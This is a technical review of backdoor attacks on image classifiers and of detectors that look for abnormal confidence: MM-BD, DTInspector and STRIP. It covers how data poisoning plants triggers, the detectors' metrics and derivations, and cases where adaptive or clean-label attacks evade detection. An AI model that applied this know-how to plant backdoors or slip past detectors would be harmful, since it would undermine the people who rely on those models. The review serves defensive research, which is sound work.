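# Detecting backdoored models by their over-confidence: entropy tests, dormant-neuron pruning and the over-fitting premise

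## Backdoors, triggers and what a defender can measure

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a machine-learning model by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier with a backdoor is about as accurate on ordinary pictures as one without a backdoor. When a picture contains the trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, the classifier returns the class the attacker has chosen, called the target class.

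Training a large neural network is expensive, so many users pay a third party to do it or download a finished network and adapt it, which exposes them to backdoors. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described how a backdoored network can pass the user's accuracy check because the held-out data contains no triggers. An attacker who doesn't control the training can still plant a backdoor by slipping altered examples into the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 examples to a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000 and reached an attack success rate above 90%.

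One family of defences assumes that a backdoored model over-fits its trigger, learning it so strongly that it leaves traces a defender can measure without knowing the trigger. Predictions might stay certain when the defender disturbs the input, one class might have an outsized score, or some neurons might never respond to clean data. These defences rely heavily on the over-fitting premise because the defender usually has no example of the trigger.

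### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, give an example small enough to follow in full. The task is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Playing the attacker, they took 600 training digits, stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, changed all 600 labels to "7" and trained a network on these together with the clean digits. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, was 1.2% or 1.3%. (The paper counts 50,000 training digits in one sentence and 44,000 clean ones in the next, which does not add up.)

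The finished network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, slightly better on this usual measure than a network trained without poison, which classified 98.62% correctly. The backdoored network assigned 99.86% of the stamped digits to class 7.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. The 600 stamped digits vary in shape and have little in common except the square, so weights that tie the square to "7" cut the loss on all of them. The conflict between picture and label matters here. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) removed it in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by stamping only images that already belonged to the target class and leaving the labels correct. The attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The picture alone was enough to get the label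 right, so relying on the trigger reduced the loss very little.

Checking accuracy on clean data will not reveal a backdoor. Gu and colleagues built 90 backdoored MNIST networks, one for every pairing of a source class (the digit the trigger causes the network to misclassify) with a different target class. Their error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and in some cases it was lower.

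The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class. If the target is 7, a stamped 7 classified as "7" is no evidence of a backdoor, and counting such images would give a clean network an ASR of about 10% when ten digits are equally common. Chen and colleagues allow for a stricter version in which the prediction's confidence must also exceed a set threshold. For attacks that seek any wrong answer, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines the success rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones.

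### Logits, confidence, margin and entropy

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, with the probability of class i given by p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j). Confidence is the highest of these probabilities. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. Entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), measures in bits how widely the probability is spread across classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with ten classes it cannot exceed about 3.32 bits.

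Suppose a network has only three classes, "7", "8" and "3", and that only the logit for "7" changes:

| Logits for 7, 8, 3 | Probability of 7 | Margin of 7 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 42% | 0 | 1.47 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 94% | 3 | 0.40 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 99.95% | 8 | 0.006 |

Raising the first logit further, to 20, would increase the margin to 18 but could only move the probability slightly closer to 100%. Because the margin can keep growing after confidence and entropy have nearly reached their limits, a defender who suspects that a backdoor has inflated one class's score can learn more from the logits than from the probabilities. However, the logits are often unavailable.

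### Flagging inputs, judging models, repairing them

Some defences try to flag triggered inputs as they reach a model already in service. STRIP perturbs each input and measures the entropy of the predictions. It needs the output probabilities and a small set of clean images but not the weights, so it can run on a model that the defender can only query (a "black-box" setting, as opposed to "white-box" access to the network's internals). *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) needs only the predicted label, though a few clean images per class can optionally be used to refine the test. Because these defences look for triggered inputs, they cannot detect a backdoor until the attacker starts using it.

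Judging a whole model before deployment is harder in one respect, because the defender may have no triggered input to examine. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) search for the input that gives each class its largest margin and check whether one class stands out. Their method needs no clean images, but it follows gradients through the network, so in practice the defender needs the weights. They assume that the defender has no honest model for the same task to compare with, and point out that a defender who had one could use it instead.

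Repair requires the most from a defender. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay dormant on clean data, so the defender must be able to edit the network and have a set of clean validation examples. Wang and colleagues propose a repair that caps each neuron's activation, leaves the weights unchanged and needs only a few clean images. A repair does not necessarily reveal whether the network had a backdoor, as Nguyen and Tran (2020) point out about Fine-Pruning in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*.

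A defender who has the training set could also search it for poisoned examples. The three methods above assume that the defender can't do this, and Gao and colleagues think an attacker is extremely unlikely to give the user the poisoned data.

A detector's false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags as triggered, and its false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs it wrongly passes as clean. Since the defender has no triggered examples, in practice they choose a tolerable FRR, set the threshold on clean inputs to match, and accept whatever FAR results. Even an FRR of 1% may be too high if triggers are rare. If 10 inputs in 10,000 carry a trigger, a detector that catches all 10 will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only roughly one alarm in eleven will be real.

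Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Guo and colleagues mark anything below 0.55 as a failure. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a high false acceptance rate (FAR) at the low false rejection rate (FRR) that a working system needs.

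### The attacks a test has to face

The stamped square is the easiest kind of trigger to describe, and later attacks use very different ones. Wang and colleagues write the classical triggers as formulas. A blended trigger turns a clean picture x into (1 − αm)x + αmu, computed pixel by pixel, where u is the pattern, m is a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, and α sets how strongly the pattern shows. When α is 1, the pattern replaces the pixels beneath it, which gives the fixed patch. An additive trigger adds a small perturbation v to x and clips the result to the legal range of pixel values.

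Other attacks use no fixed pattern. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole picture slightly. In its test, people misjudged 38.6% of the warped pictures, against 8.7% of those with a patch. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack now known as ISSBA, which gives each picture its own faint noise. Attacks also differ in how they label poisoned pictures and in which pictures the trigger affects. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, separates dirty-label attacks, which pair poisoned pictures with the attacker's label, from clean-label attacks, whose labels still fit the pictures. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) introduced TaCT, whose trigger redirects only pictures from chosen classes.

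| Attack type | Example | How the trigger looks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | BadNets, by Gu and colleagues | The same small mark in the same place, such as a bright pattern in a corner |
| Blended pattern | Chen and colleagues | A second image or pattern laid faintly over the picture |
| Clean-label | Turner and colleagues | A corner pattern, sometimes a faint one, on training pictures that keep a correct label |
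| Warping | WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran | A slight bend across the whole picture, with nothing added |
| Sample-specific | ISSBA, by Li and colleagues; the input-aware attack, by Nguyen and Tran | A different pattern for every picture; in ISSBA, faint noise over the whole of it |
| Source-specific | TaCT, in *Demon in the Variant* | Any of the above, but effective only on the source classes |

The types overlap. A source-specific backdoor may well use a fixed patch, and a clean-label attack may use a blended pattern.

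### Three claims inside one premise

The over-fitting premise combines claims that are easy to confuse. The literature has no settled names for them, so the names used here were coined for this report.

- The dominance claim holds that the trigger fixes the prediction whatever else the input contains.
- On the confidence claim, the trigger yields abnormally high confidence, or an abnormally large margin, for the target class.
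- According to the separate-neurons claim, the backdoor sits in neurons that clean inputs leave inactive.

Any of them can be true while another is false. For example, suppose the square always makes an MNIST network's logit for "7" exactly 1 higher than the other nine logits, which are all equal. The network then classifies every stamped digit as a 7, so the trigger dominates completely, but with only 23% confidence. A test for low entropy would miss this backdoor, although counting the predicted labels would reveal it.

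Something close to the reverse also happens. Gao and colleagues trained a source-specific backdoor on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with seven source classes and "horse" as the target. The trigger succeeded on 98.20% of pictures from the source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. This backdoor lacks dominance by design, but the network could still be extremely confident about the pictures on which the trigger works.

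The evidence for separate neurons began with *BadNets*. In a network for traffic signs, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active if and only if the trigger was present. Li and colleagues suspect that the separation was this clean largely because the triggers were simple. A network needs only a few independent neurons to encode one fixed pattern, but a trigger that changes with every picture may not produce such a clean separation. If they are right, the separate-neurons claim partly reflects how early attacks were designed. A network could also send every stamped digit to class 7 with near certainty while using the same neurons that it uses for ordinary sevens.

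"Over-fitting" is a loose term for what a backdoored model does. A model is usually said to over-fit when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Had Gao and colleagues relabelled 600 random digits as "7" without stamping them, a large enough network might have memorised the 600, but there would have been no trigger to redirect new digits. The response to a trigger does carry over to new inputs. Gu and colleagues measured their success rates on test images that the attacker had never had. In the input-aware attack, the trigger is also new at test time, and success on CIFAR-10 was still 99.32%. Turner and colleagues speak of models that "memorize" the trigger, which is fair if it means that the network has learned one pattern very thoroughly. In this literature, "over-fitting" has to mean a disproportionate response to a single feature, and whether the response is disproportionate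 should be measured case by case.

The two founding defences were originally based on arguments other than over-fitting. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor is useful to an attacker because its trigger works on any input, and that this same property makes the predictions suspiciously constant. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a network must have spare neurons if it can learn to misbehave on triggered inputs without getting worse on clean ones, and that those neurons might be removable. Wang and colleagues made over-fitting the central argument in 2022. They argued that real birds differ in species, angle and light while the backdoor pattern repeats across poisoned pictures, and that this repetition raises the target class's logit and lowers the others.

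## Detecting a backdoored model by its abnormally large margins

Wang and colleagues argue that repeating a trigger raises the target class's logit and lowers the others. If so, some input should give the target class a far larger margin than any input gives another class. Their detector, MM-BD (maximum-margin-based backdoor detection), searches for that input, which need not resemble the real trigger or any real picture.

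Wang and colleagues first illustrated the idea on points in the plane. Each of three classes was a mixture of many Gaussian clusters, to imitate the variety of natural features. They generated 500 training points per class, added either 10 or 100 poisoned points labelled as class 3, and trained a small network with three hidden layers on each set. Both networks classified about 91% of clean test points correctly. The backdoor worked on 92% of triggered points in the network trained with 10 poisoned points and 99% in the one trained with 100. In both networks, the largest margin for class 3 was abnormally large compared with those for classes 1 and 2, and the difference was more obvious with 100 poisoned points.

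The MM-BD paper also compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one clean and one with a backdoor targeting "deer". At the input found to maximise the "deer" logit, the other nine logits were much lower in the backdoored classifier than in the clean one, although the search was not designed to lower them. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the result explains why MM-BD maximises the margin, which reflects both a higher target logit and lower other logits, rather than the target logit alone.

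Maximising the logit alone would also cause false alarms. In a clean classifier for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the input with the highest "plunger" logit also had a high "drumstick" logit, possibly because the two objects look alike, so the margin for "plunger" was small. If many classes have such neighbours, a class without one will look like an outlier even in a clean model.

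### The linear argument and its limits

Wang and colleagues support the idea with a short derivation. They assume a linear classifier, whose logit for class c is the dot product w_c·x of a weight vector w_c and the picture x. They also assume that after training it classifies every training picture, including the poisoned ones, with a margin of at least τ. They then consider a clean picture x from source class s and a poisoned copy x + v labelled as target class t, where v is an additive trigger.

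1. For the clean picture, w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ.
2. For the poisoned copy, w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ.
3. Adding the two lines cancels every term in x and leaves w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ.

Let τ be 3, and let x be a picture of a 3 with a logit of 8 for "3" and 5 for "7". In the poisoned copy, "7" must lead by at least 3, say by 10 to 7. The trigger has then added 5 to the logit for "7" and taken 1 from the logit for "3". This swing of 6 cancels the picture's lead for "3" and gives "7" an equal lead. If the trigger alone is the input, "7" leads "3" by 6, twice the minimum for an ordinary training picture.

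The algebra is correct, but it doesn't justify the detector, because τ and 2τ are both minimums and MM-BD compares maximums. A clean class can have a maximum margin well above 2τ. In the same linear model, doubling every pixel value doubles every logit, so an ordinary picture with a margin of τ becomes one with a margin of 2τ, as long as the pixels stay within their legal range.

The bound also covers only two classes. A margin is a lead over the best of all the other classes, and the trigger might raise the logit of one of those as well. Suppose the picture of a 3 had a logit of 1 for "8", and the trigger adds 5 to that too. The poisoned copy then has logits of 10, 7 and 6 for "7", "3" and "8", which satisfies the training condition. But the trigger alone gives "7" and "8" the same logit, so the margin of "7" is zero. The bound does apply to the margin if the attacker poisons pictures from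 every class except "7", because the inequality then holds against each of them. MM-BD should therefore do better against attacks with many source classes than against attacks with one.

The derivation assumes an additive trigger, but the change that a patch makes depends on what it covers, so no single v represents it. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of poisoned pictures. One poisoned picture, if the model fits it with margin τ, gives the same 2τ as a thousand. The bound therefore can't explain why the gap in the toy experiment was wider with 100 points than with 10. Any link between the poisoning rate and the margin has to come from how networks train, and only experiments can establish it.

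### From margins to a p-value

For each class, MM-BD starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the class's margin (gradient ascent), keeping them within the legal range, until the margin practically stops growing. Because the search can get stuck on a local peak, Wang and colleagues run it from 30 random starts per class and keep the largest margin.

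The detector then has K margins, one per class, and must decide whether the largest, r_max, is abnormal. It sets r_max aside and fits a Gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers) to the other K − 1. Let H0(r) be the share of this fitted distribution that lies below r. The p-value is

p = 1 − H0(r_max)^(K−1),

the probability that the largest of K − 1 independent draws from the fitted distribution would reach r_max. If p is below 0.05, MM-BD raises an alarm and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

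With ten classes the exponent is 9, and the test raises an alarm if r_max lies above about 99.4% of the fitted distribution. For example, an r_max at 99% gives p = 1 − 0.99^9 = 0.086, which raises no alarm, while one at 99.5% gives p = 1 − 0.995^9 = 0.044, which does. With 200 classes the threshold rises to about 99.97%, because the largest of 200 ordinary margins tends to lie further out than the largest of ten.

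In theory, a clean model has a 5% chance of being falsely flagged. But nine margins give only a rough estimate of the distribution. Leaving out the largest margin also biases the fit, because in a clean model that margin belongs to the same distribution as the rest, and without it the fitted tail is too thin. Both problems shrink as the number of classes grows.

### Results on standard attacks

Wang and colleagues used five triggers. The "chessboard" brightens every other pixel by 3 levels out of 255, and the "one-pixel" trigger brightens a single pixel by 75 levels. Two others are small patches, one of random noise and one of a single colour, and the last is a noise patch blended in at 20% strength. On CIFAR-10 they poisoned 500 to 2,000 pictures, compared with 50,000 clean training pictures. They counted a detection only if MM-BD also named the right target class. The table also includes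 two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of photographs) and GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs). Each figure comes from 10 to 30 models.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, nine source classes | CIFAR-100, all other classes | GTSRB, all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 86.7% | 90.0% | 60% | 73.3% |
| One pixel | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
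| Noise patch | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 76.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Blended patch | 86.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean models passed | 86.7% | (same models) | 100% | 90.0% |

On TinyImageNet they tried only the noise patch. MM-BD detected nine of ten backdoored models and passed all ten clean ones.

For every trigger, detection on CIFAR-10 was better with nine source classes than with one, as expected from the linear argument. The chessboard was the hardest trigger to detect on the two larger datasets. Wang and colleagues found that it raises neuron activations only slightly above those on clean images, which fits poorly with the idea that a backdoor works through a few abnormally strong responses. Still, MM-BD's results depended much less on the type of trigger than those of the other detectors. Neural Cleanse, an older test that looks for a small patch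 that can make a model misclassify many images, detected 96.7% of the noise-patch models with nine source classes but only 36.7% of the corresponding one-pixel models. It also correctly identified only 56.7% of clean models as clean.

MM-BD flagged 4 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models (13.3%) at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. At least that many false alarms would occur about 6% of the time even if the true rate were 5%. But later measurements also suggest a higher rate, and the paper's reviewers raised concerns about false alarms on datasets with few classes. In a separate tally of CIFAR-10 models, Wang and colleagues found a false positive rate of 11.3% and a detection rate of 91.3% at the usual threshold. Tightening the threshold to 0.01 lowered the false positive rate to 6.7% and the detection rate to 85.3%. At 0.005 there were no false positives, and detection fell to 82.3%. A stricter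 threshold looks worthwhile for a defender who checks many clean models.

The detector also did well against attacks without a fixed pattern, catching all ten WaNet models and eight of ten models with the input-aware attack. The attacks' success rates were 96% and 99%, respectively. The original argument doesn't easily explain these results, since no identical patch repeats across the poisoned pictures. Wang and colleagues answer that such triggers still resemble one another in the network's internal features. This is plausible, but it makes the argument less useful for predicting whether the detector will catch a new attack, because a defender can't tell from the pictures whether the triggers' internal features will be similar.

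The p-value cannot detect a backdoor in which every class is a target for some other class, because none of the K margins is then ordinary enough to fit the Gamma distribution to. Wang and colleagues showed that the margins still separated target classes from the classes of clean models almost perfectly. But using the margins this way requires choosing a threshold from outside knowledge, such as clean models for the same task, which the defender is assumed not to have.

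### Other causes of a large margin

Poisoning adds pictures to the target class, so the large margin might only reflect that class having more data. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues balanced a poisoned training set at 4,000 pictures per class, and MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. They also trained clean models with extra pictures of trucks and 1,000 pictures of every other class. MM-BD worked with a moderate surplus of trucks but raised false alarms when the surplus was severe. Finally, they trained a clean model with an incentive to give one class a large margin. Its accuracy was normal, at 91.42%, but MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. A large margin is therefore evidence that something in training favoured one class, but the defender still has to work out what it was.

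A backdoor can also work without an abnormally large margin for the target class. In Wang and colleagues' strongest test, an attacker who knew the detector and controlled the training produced a model that MM-BD failed to flag (p = 0.34). The model still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.04% and a clean accuracy of 88.75%.

MM-BD detected all five backdoored CIFAR-10 models that Wang and colleagues trained with differential privacy. This training limits over-fitting by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding noise, which makes memorisation harder. It shrank the margins of all classes considerably, but MM-BD compares classes with one another and not with a fixed standard, which is presumably why it still worked. The models' clean accuracy was only 58%, against about 91% with ordinary training, so few people would deploy them. Wang and colleagues also give no false positive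 rate for clean models trained with the same noise.

In tests on speech, where the trigger covered 40 of the 8,000 samples in each recording of a spoken command, MM-BD classified all ten backdoored and all ten clean models correctly. On point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space, it detected seven of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that naturally occurring triggers in clean point-cloud models make them harder to distinguish from backdoored ones.

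### How much poison the detector needs

Wang and colleagues' most informative series uses Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. They give the amount of poison as a percentage, which must refer to the target class, not the whole training set, because the attack alters only target-class pictures and these make up 10% of CIFAR-10. On that reading, they poisoned between 20 and 1,250 pictures.

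| Poisoning rate | ASR | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, there was hardly any backdoor to detect. At 1.5%, the trigger worked about two times in three, and MM-BD missed four models in ten. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is reliable for attacks that succeed more than 80% of the time. But the poisoning rate and the attack success rate rise together in this series, so we can't tell from it which of them the margin depends on.

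In a later study, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) separated the two by giving each attack the smallest poisoning rate at which it still had a high ASR. Miller and Kesidis also helped develop MM-BD, so the test is unlikely to be biased against it. For each attack, the three trained ten models and ran the detector five times on each. The table shows MM-BD's detection rate on CIFAR-10, with the poisoning rate, here as a share of the whole training set, in brackets. Bpp is an attack that slightly coarsens a picture's colours.

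| Attack | Nine source classes | One source class |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 82% (0.1%) | 66% (0.1%) |
| Chessboard | 100% (0.5%) | 32% (0.2%) |
| One pixel | 100% (0.5%) | 68% (3%) |
| Blended | 98% (5%) | 52% (2%) |
| WaNet | 90% (5%) | 0% (5%) |
| Input-aware | 76% (5%) | 10% (3%) |
| Bpp | 0% (1%) | 0% (1%) |

A high ASR doesn't guarantee an abnormal margin. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the misses to the low poisoning rates, and report much better detection at higher ones. The number of source classes seems to matter at least as much. For WaNet, detection fell from 90% to zero between the two columns, although the poisoning rate was the same. For the one-pixel trigger, detection fell even though the attacker poisoned six times as many images.

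MM-BD passed 86% of clean models on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the earlier figure, but only 76% on GTSRB and 78% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. With all other classes as sources, it detected every WaNet model on TinyImageNet and none of the input-aware ones. When Yang and colleagues tried their own new attack on CIFAR-10 with one source class, its detection rate was between 0% and 40%.

They attribute the target class's largest margin to both the trigger and the class's natural features, and every other class's largest margin to natural features alone. Some classes have such distinctive features that their margins are very large even without a trigger. Such a class causes a false alarm in a clean model, and in a backdoored model its margin can match the target class's, so that the target no longer stands out.

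Yang and colleagues show how to separate the two parts in a simplified linear model. They suppose that each class's weights are a weighted sum of its own clean training examples, and that the target class's weights also include a poisoned example. This leaves out the fact that training usually also pushes a class's weights away from the examples of other classes. If the search for each class is restricted to inputs at right angles to all of that class's clean examples, an ordinary class's logit is always exactly zero. The target class's logit still depends on the part of the poisoned example at right angles to the clean ones, so only the target can have a positive logit.

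A deep network needs an approximation, so Yang and colleagues use ten clean pictures per class to learn which features in the last convolutional layer the network relies on to recognise that class. They then maximise the margin as before, but subtract a penalty when the input's features resemble these natural ones. This raised the share of clean CIFAR-10 models that the test passed from 86% to 96%, and detection of the noise patch with one source class from 66% to 96%. Detection of WaNet with one source class rose only from 0% to 20%. The improved test also loses one of MM-BD's main attractions because it needs clean data.

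Two other papers report failures. *ArcGen* (2025), which proposes a competing detector, tested MM-BD on ImageNet models with the standard BadNets attack. Depending on the network architecture, the AUROC ranged from 0.94 down to 0.47, which is no better than chance. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduced a clean-label attack that MM-BD failed to detect, returning a p-value of 0.99 on both CIFAR-10 and a larger image dataset. The results of Yang and colleagues make these failures easy to believe, even though researchers proposing a new attack or a rival detector benefit from reporting them.

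### Looking for confidence in the training data

A second detector, DTInspector, applies the confidence claim to the poisoned training examples. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind MM-BD, introduced it in *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks*. They consider attackers who can poison the data but don't control the training. They argue that such an attack can achieve a high ASR with little poison only if the model becomes unusually confident about the poisoned examples.

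They support the argument with a theorem. Let g be the best classifier for the clean data and g_a the best for the poisoned data, and let R be a classifier's expected loss on the clean data. If the attack leaves clean predictions unchanged, then with high probability

R(g_a) − R(g) ≤ (terms that shrink as the data grows) + 2 Σ_z a_z Σ_i |ℓ(g(x_i), z) − ℓ(g_a(x_i), t)|.

Here a_z is the share of class z that the attacker has poisoned. The inner sum runs over the poisoned pictures and compares the loss ℓ on each one under its true label z before poisoning with the loss under the target label t afterwards. Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a large difference in R as a sign that a high ASR is possible. If the model is about equally confident before and after poisoning, and few pictures are poisoned, the right-hand side is small and they infer that the attack is probably weak.

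That inference is weak. The theorem doesn't include ASR. A network could be 99% confident of each picture's true class before poisoning and 99% confident of the target class afterwards. The last term would then be zero, yet the backdoor could work perfectly. The derivation also treats the trigger as too small to matter, although the trigger is the only thing that lets a network give the same picture two different labels.

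The measurements are better support. On CIFAR-10, once a BadNets attack succeeded 85% of the time, the network's average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned training pictures and 0.92 on clean ones from the target class. Wang, Yao and colleagues raised the poisoning rate until each of the six attacks they tried succeeded more than 95% of the time, and found that in all six the network was more confident on most poisoned pictures than on clean ones. But the three-point gap in the BadNets measurement is small, and that network's clean accuracy was only about 85%. A stronger network that is nearly certain about its clean training pictures would leave less room for a gap.

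DTInspector therefore uses confidence only to sort the data. For each class it proceeds as follows.

1. It ranks the training pictures by the model's confidence, then takes the 50 highest and the 50 lowest.
2. It learns a small patch that, when pasted on the high-confidence pictures, moves nearly all of them (usually at least 95%) out of the class.
3. It pastes the same patch on the low-confidence pictures and records the transfer ratio, which is the share of them that also leave the class.

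In a clean class, the patch has to overcome the natural features, so it should also change the model's predictions for low-confidence pictures. In the target class, the high-confidence pictures mostly carry the trigger, and the easiest way to change their predictions is to cover it. That patch does little to pictures without a trigger, so the transfer ratio is low. DTInspector flags a model if one class's ratio has an anomaly index above 3.5, where the index is the ratio's distance from the median relative to the typical distance. It does not flag a model whose ratios are all above 90%, because a class at 95% would otherwise look like an outlier among classes at 100%.

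DTInspector relies mostly on the patch to tell backdoored models from clean ones. When Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the high- and low-confidence pictures directly through the network's internal features, without the patch, they wrongly flagged the clean CIFAR-10 model with an index of 6.95. DTInspector gave the same model an index of 2.47.

Across four datasets and six attacks, DTInspector gave the right answer in 20 of 21 combinations. In the paper's listed examples, clean models had indices between 0.98 and 2.47, and backdoored ones between 4.47 and 199.65. The one failure was on face images, with a trigger that imitated a reflection and covered the middle of the face, where almost any patch will change the prediction. The indices listed for clean models come from only one model per dataset, so they are weak evidence of how often the test would raise a false alarm.

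In *Confidence Matters*, an earlier version of the work, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) varied the poisoning rate of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 from 50% down to 0.05%. DTInspector detected the backdoor at every rate they tried down to 0.07% (about 35 pictures), where the ASR was 72%. It missed the backdoor at 0.06%, where the ASR was 66%. They consider an attack at that level less effective, but a trigger that works two times in three could still do a lot of damage. The index didn't rise steadily with the poisoning rate. It was 199.65 at 3%, 18.20 at 20% and 51.94 at 50%, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the model has learned the trigger.

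DTInspector needs the training data, including the poisoned pictures, so it suits someone who has trained a model on pictures from the web and worries that some were tampered with. They can also use the learned patch to find suspicious pictures, delete them and retrain, which cut the ASR of the BadNets attack from 96% to 8%. Someone who has downloaded a finished model doesn't have its training data, so MM-BD is the only one of the two detectors they can use.

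## The entropy test on blended inputs (STRIP)

Unlike MM-BD and DTInspector, STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation") works when someone can only query a model and read its output probabilities.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with their backdoored MNIST network, whose trigger is a small square and whose target class is "7". They blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, and the predicted digit changed from blend to blend. They then stamped the square on the 8 and repeated the blends, and the network predicted "7" every time. It also always predicted "7" when they blended each of three more stamped digits with 1,000 random digits.

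### From blended copies to a score

STRIP processes an input x in six steps.

1. It makes N copies of x.
2. It draws N clean images t_1, …, t_N at random and blends one into each copy, giving x_n = a·x + b·t_n, where a and b are the blending weights.
3. It runs the model on every blend.
4. It computes H_n, the entropy of the output for blend n.
5. It averages these entropies, H = (1/N) Σ_n H_n.
6. It flags x as triggered if H is at or below a threshold.

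Suppose a model has three classes, and every blend of a clean picture gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in some order. Each output then has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits, so H is 1.49. Suppose another picture carries a trigger that survives the blending, and every blend of it gives (0.99, 0.01, 0). Each output then has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so H is 0.08. Any threshold between 0.08 and 1.49 separates the two pictures.

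### Certainty is not agreement

Gao and colleagues justify STRIP with the dominance claim, that the trigger determines the prediction whatever else the input contains. They describe H as a measure of how random the predicted classes are. But the formula computes each blend's entropy separately, without comparing predictions across blends. It therefore measures how certain the model is about each blend, which is closer to the confidence claim.

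The table compares STRIP's H with the entropy of the average prediction, which a defender gets by averaging the probabilities across blends and then computing one entropy. The two differ when a model confidently assigns each blend to a different class.

| Outputs for three blends | STRIP's H | Entropy of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) each time | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| (0.99, 0.01, 0) each time | 0.08 | 0.08 |
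| (0.99, 0.01, 0), (0, 0.99, 0.01), (0.01, 0, 0.99) | 0.08 | 1.58 |

In the last row, the three predictions have nothing in common, as one would expect of a clean picture, yet STRIP gives that row the same score as the triggered picture above it. The gap between the two columns measures how much the predictions for the blends disagree. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same difference to measure how much the predictions of randomised versions of one network disagree on an input. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) points out that this disagreement can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If that entropy is close to zero, the predictions for the blends must be both certain and in agreement, whereas a low H guarantees only that they are certain.

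Li and colleagues describe STRIP's measure as the entropy of the average prediction, but Gao and colleagues give a different formula. Anyone comparing published STRIP scores should therefore check which formula each paper used.

STRIP can still work because a classifier is usually uncertain about a blend of two clean pictures, though how uncertain depends on the task. The average H for clean pictures was about 1 bit on CIFAR-10 but only 0.196 bits on MNIST, roughly the entropy of a prediction that is 97% for one digit and 3% for another. The MNIST network evidently gave quite confident predictions for many blends of two clean digits, even though the predicted digit varied with the overlay. STRIP doesn't measure that variation, which may be why its results in the original experiments were worst on MNIST.

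### Setting the threshold without triggered inputs

Gao and colleagues compute H for a set of clean images and assume the values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They set the threshold at the percentile that matches the chosen false rejection rate (FRR), which is μ − 2.33σ for an FRR of 1%.

With one of the CIFAR-10 triggers, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30. The formula gives a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. Gao and colleagues report 0.28, a difference that rounding could explain. Their thresholds for an FRR of 2% and 0.5% (0.36 and 0.20) also match the formula to within 0.01.

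The normal distribution fits less well near zero, because entropy can't be negative. On MNIST, with a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, zero is only 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, so the fitted curve puts about 0.4% of clean digits below zero. A defender who wants an FRR lower than that gets a negative threshold, so the test never flags anything. Gao and colleagues noticed this when they tried an FRR of 0.05%.

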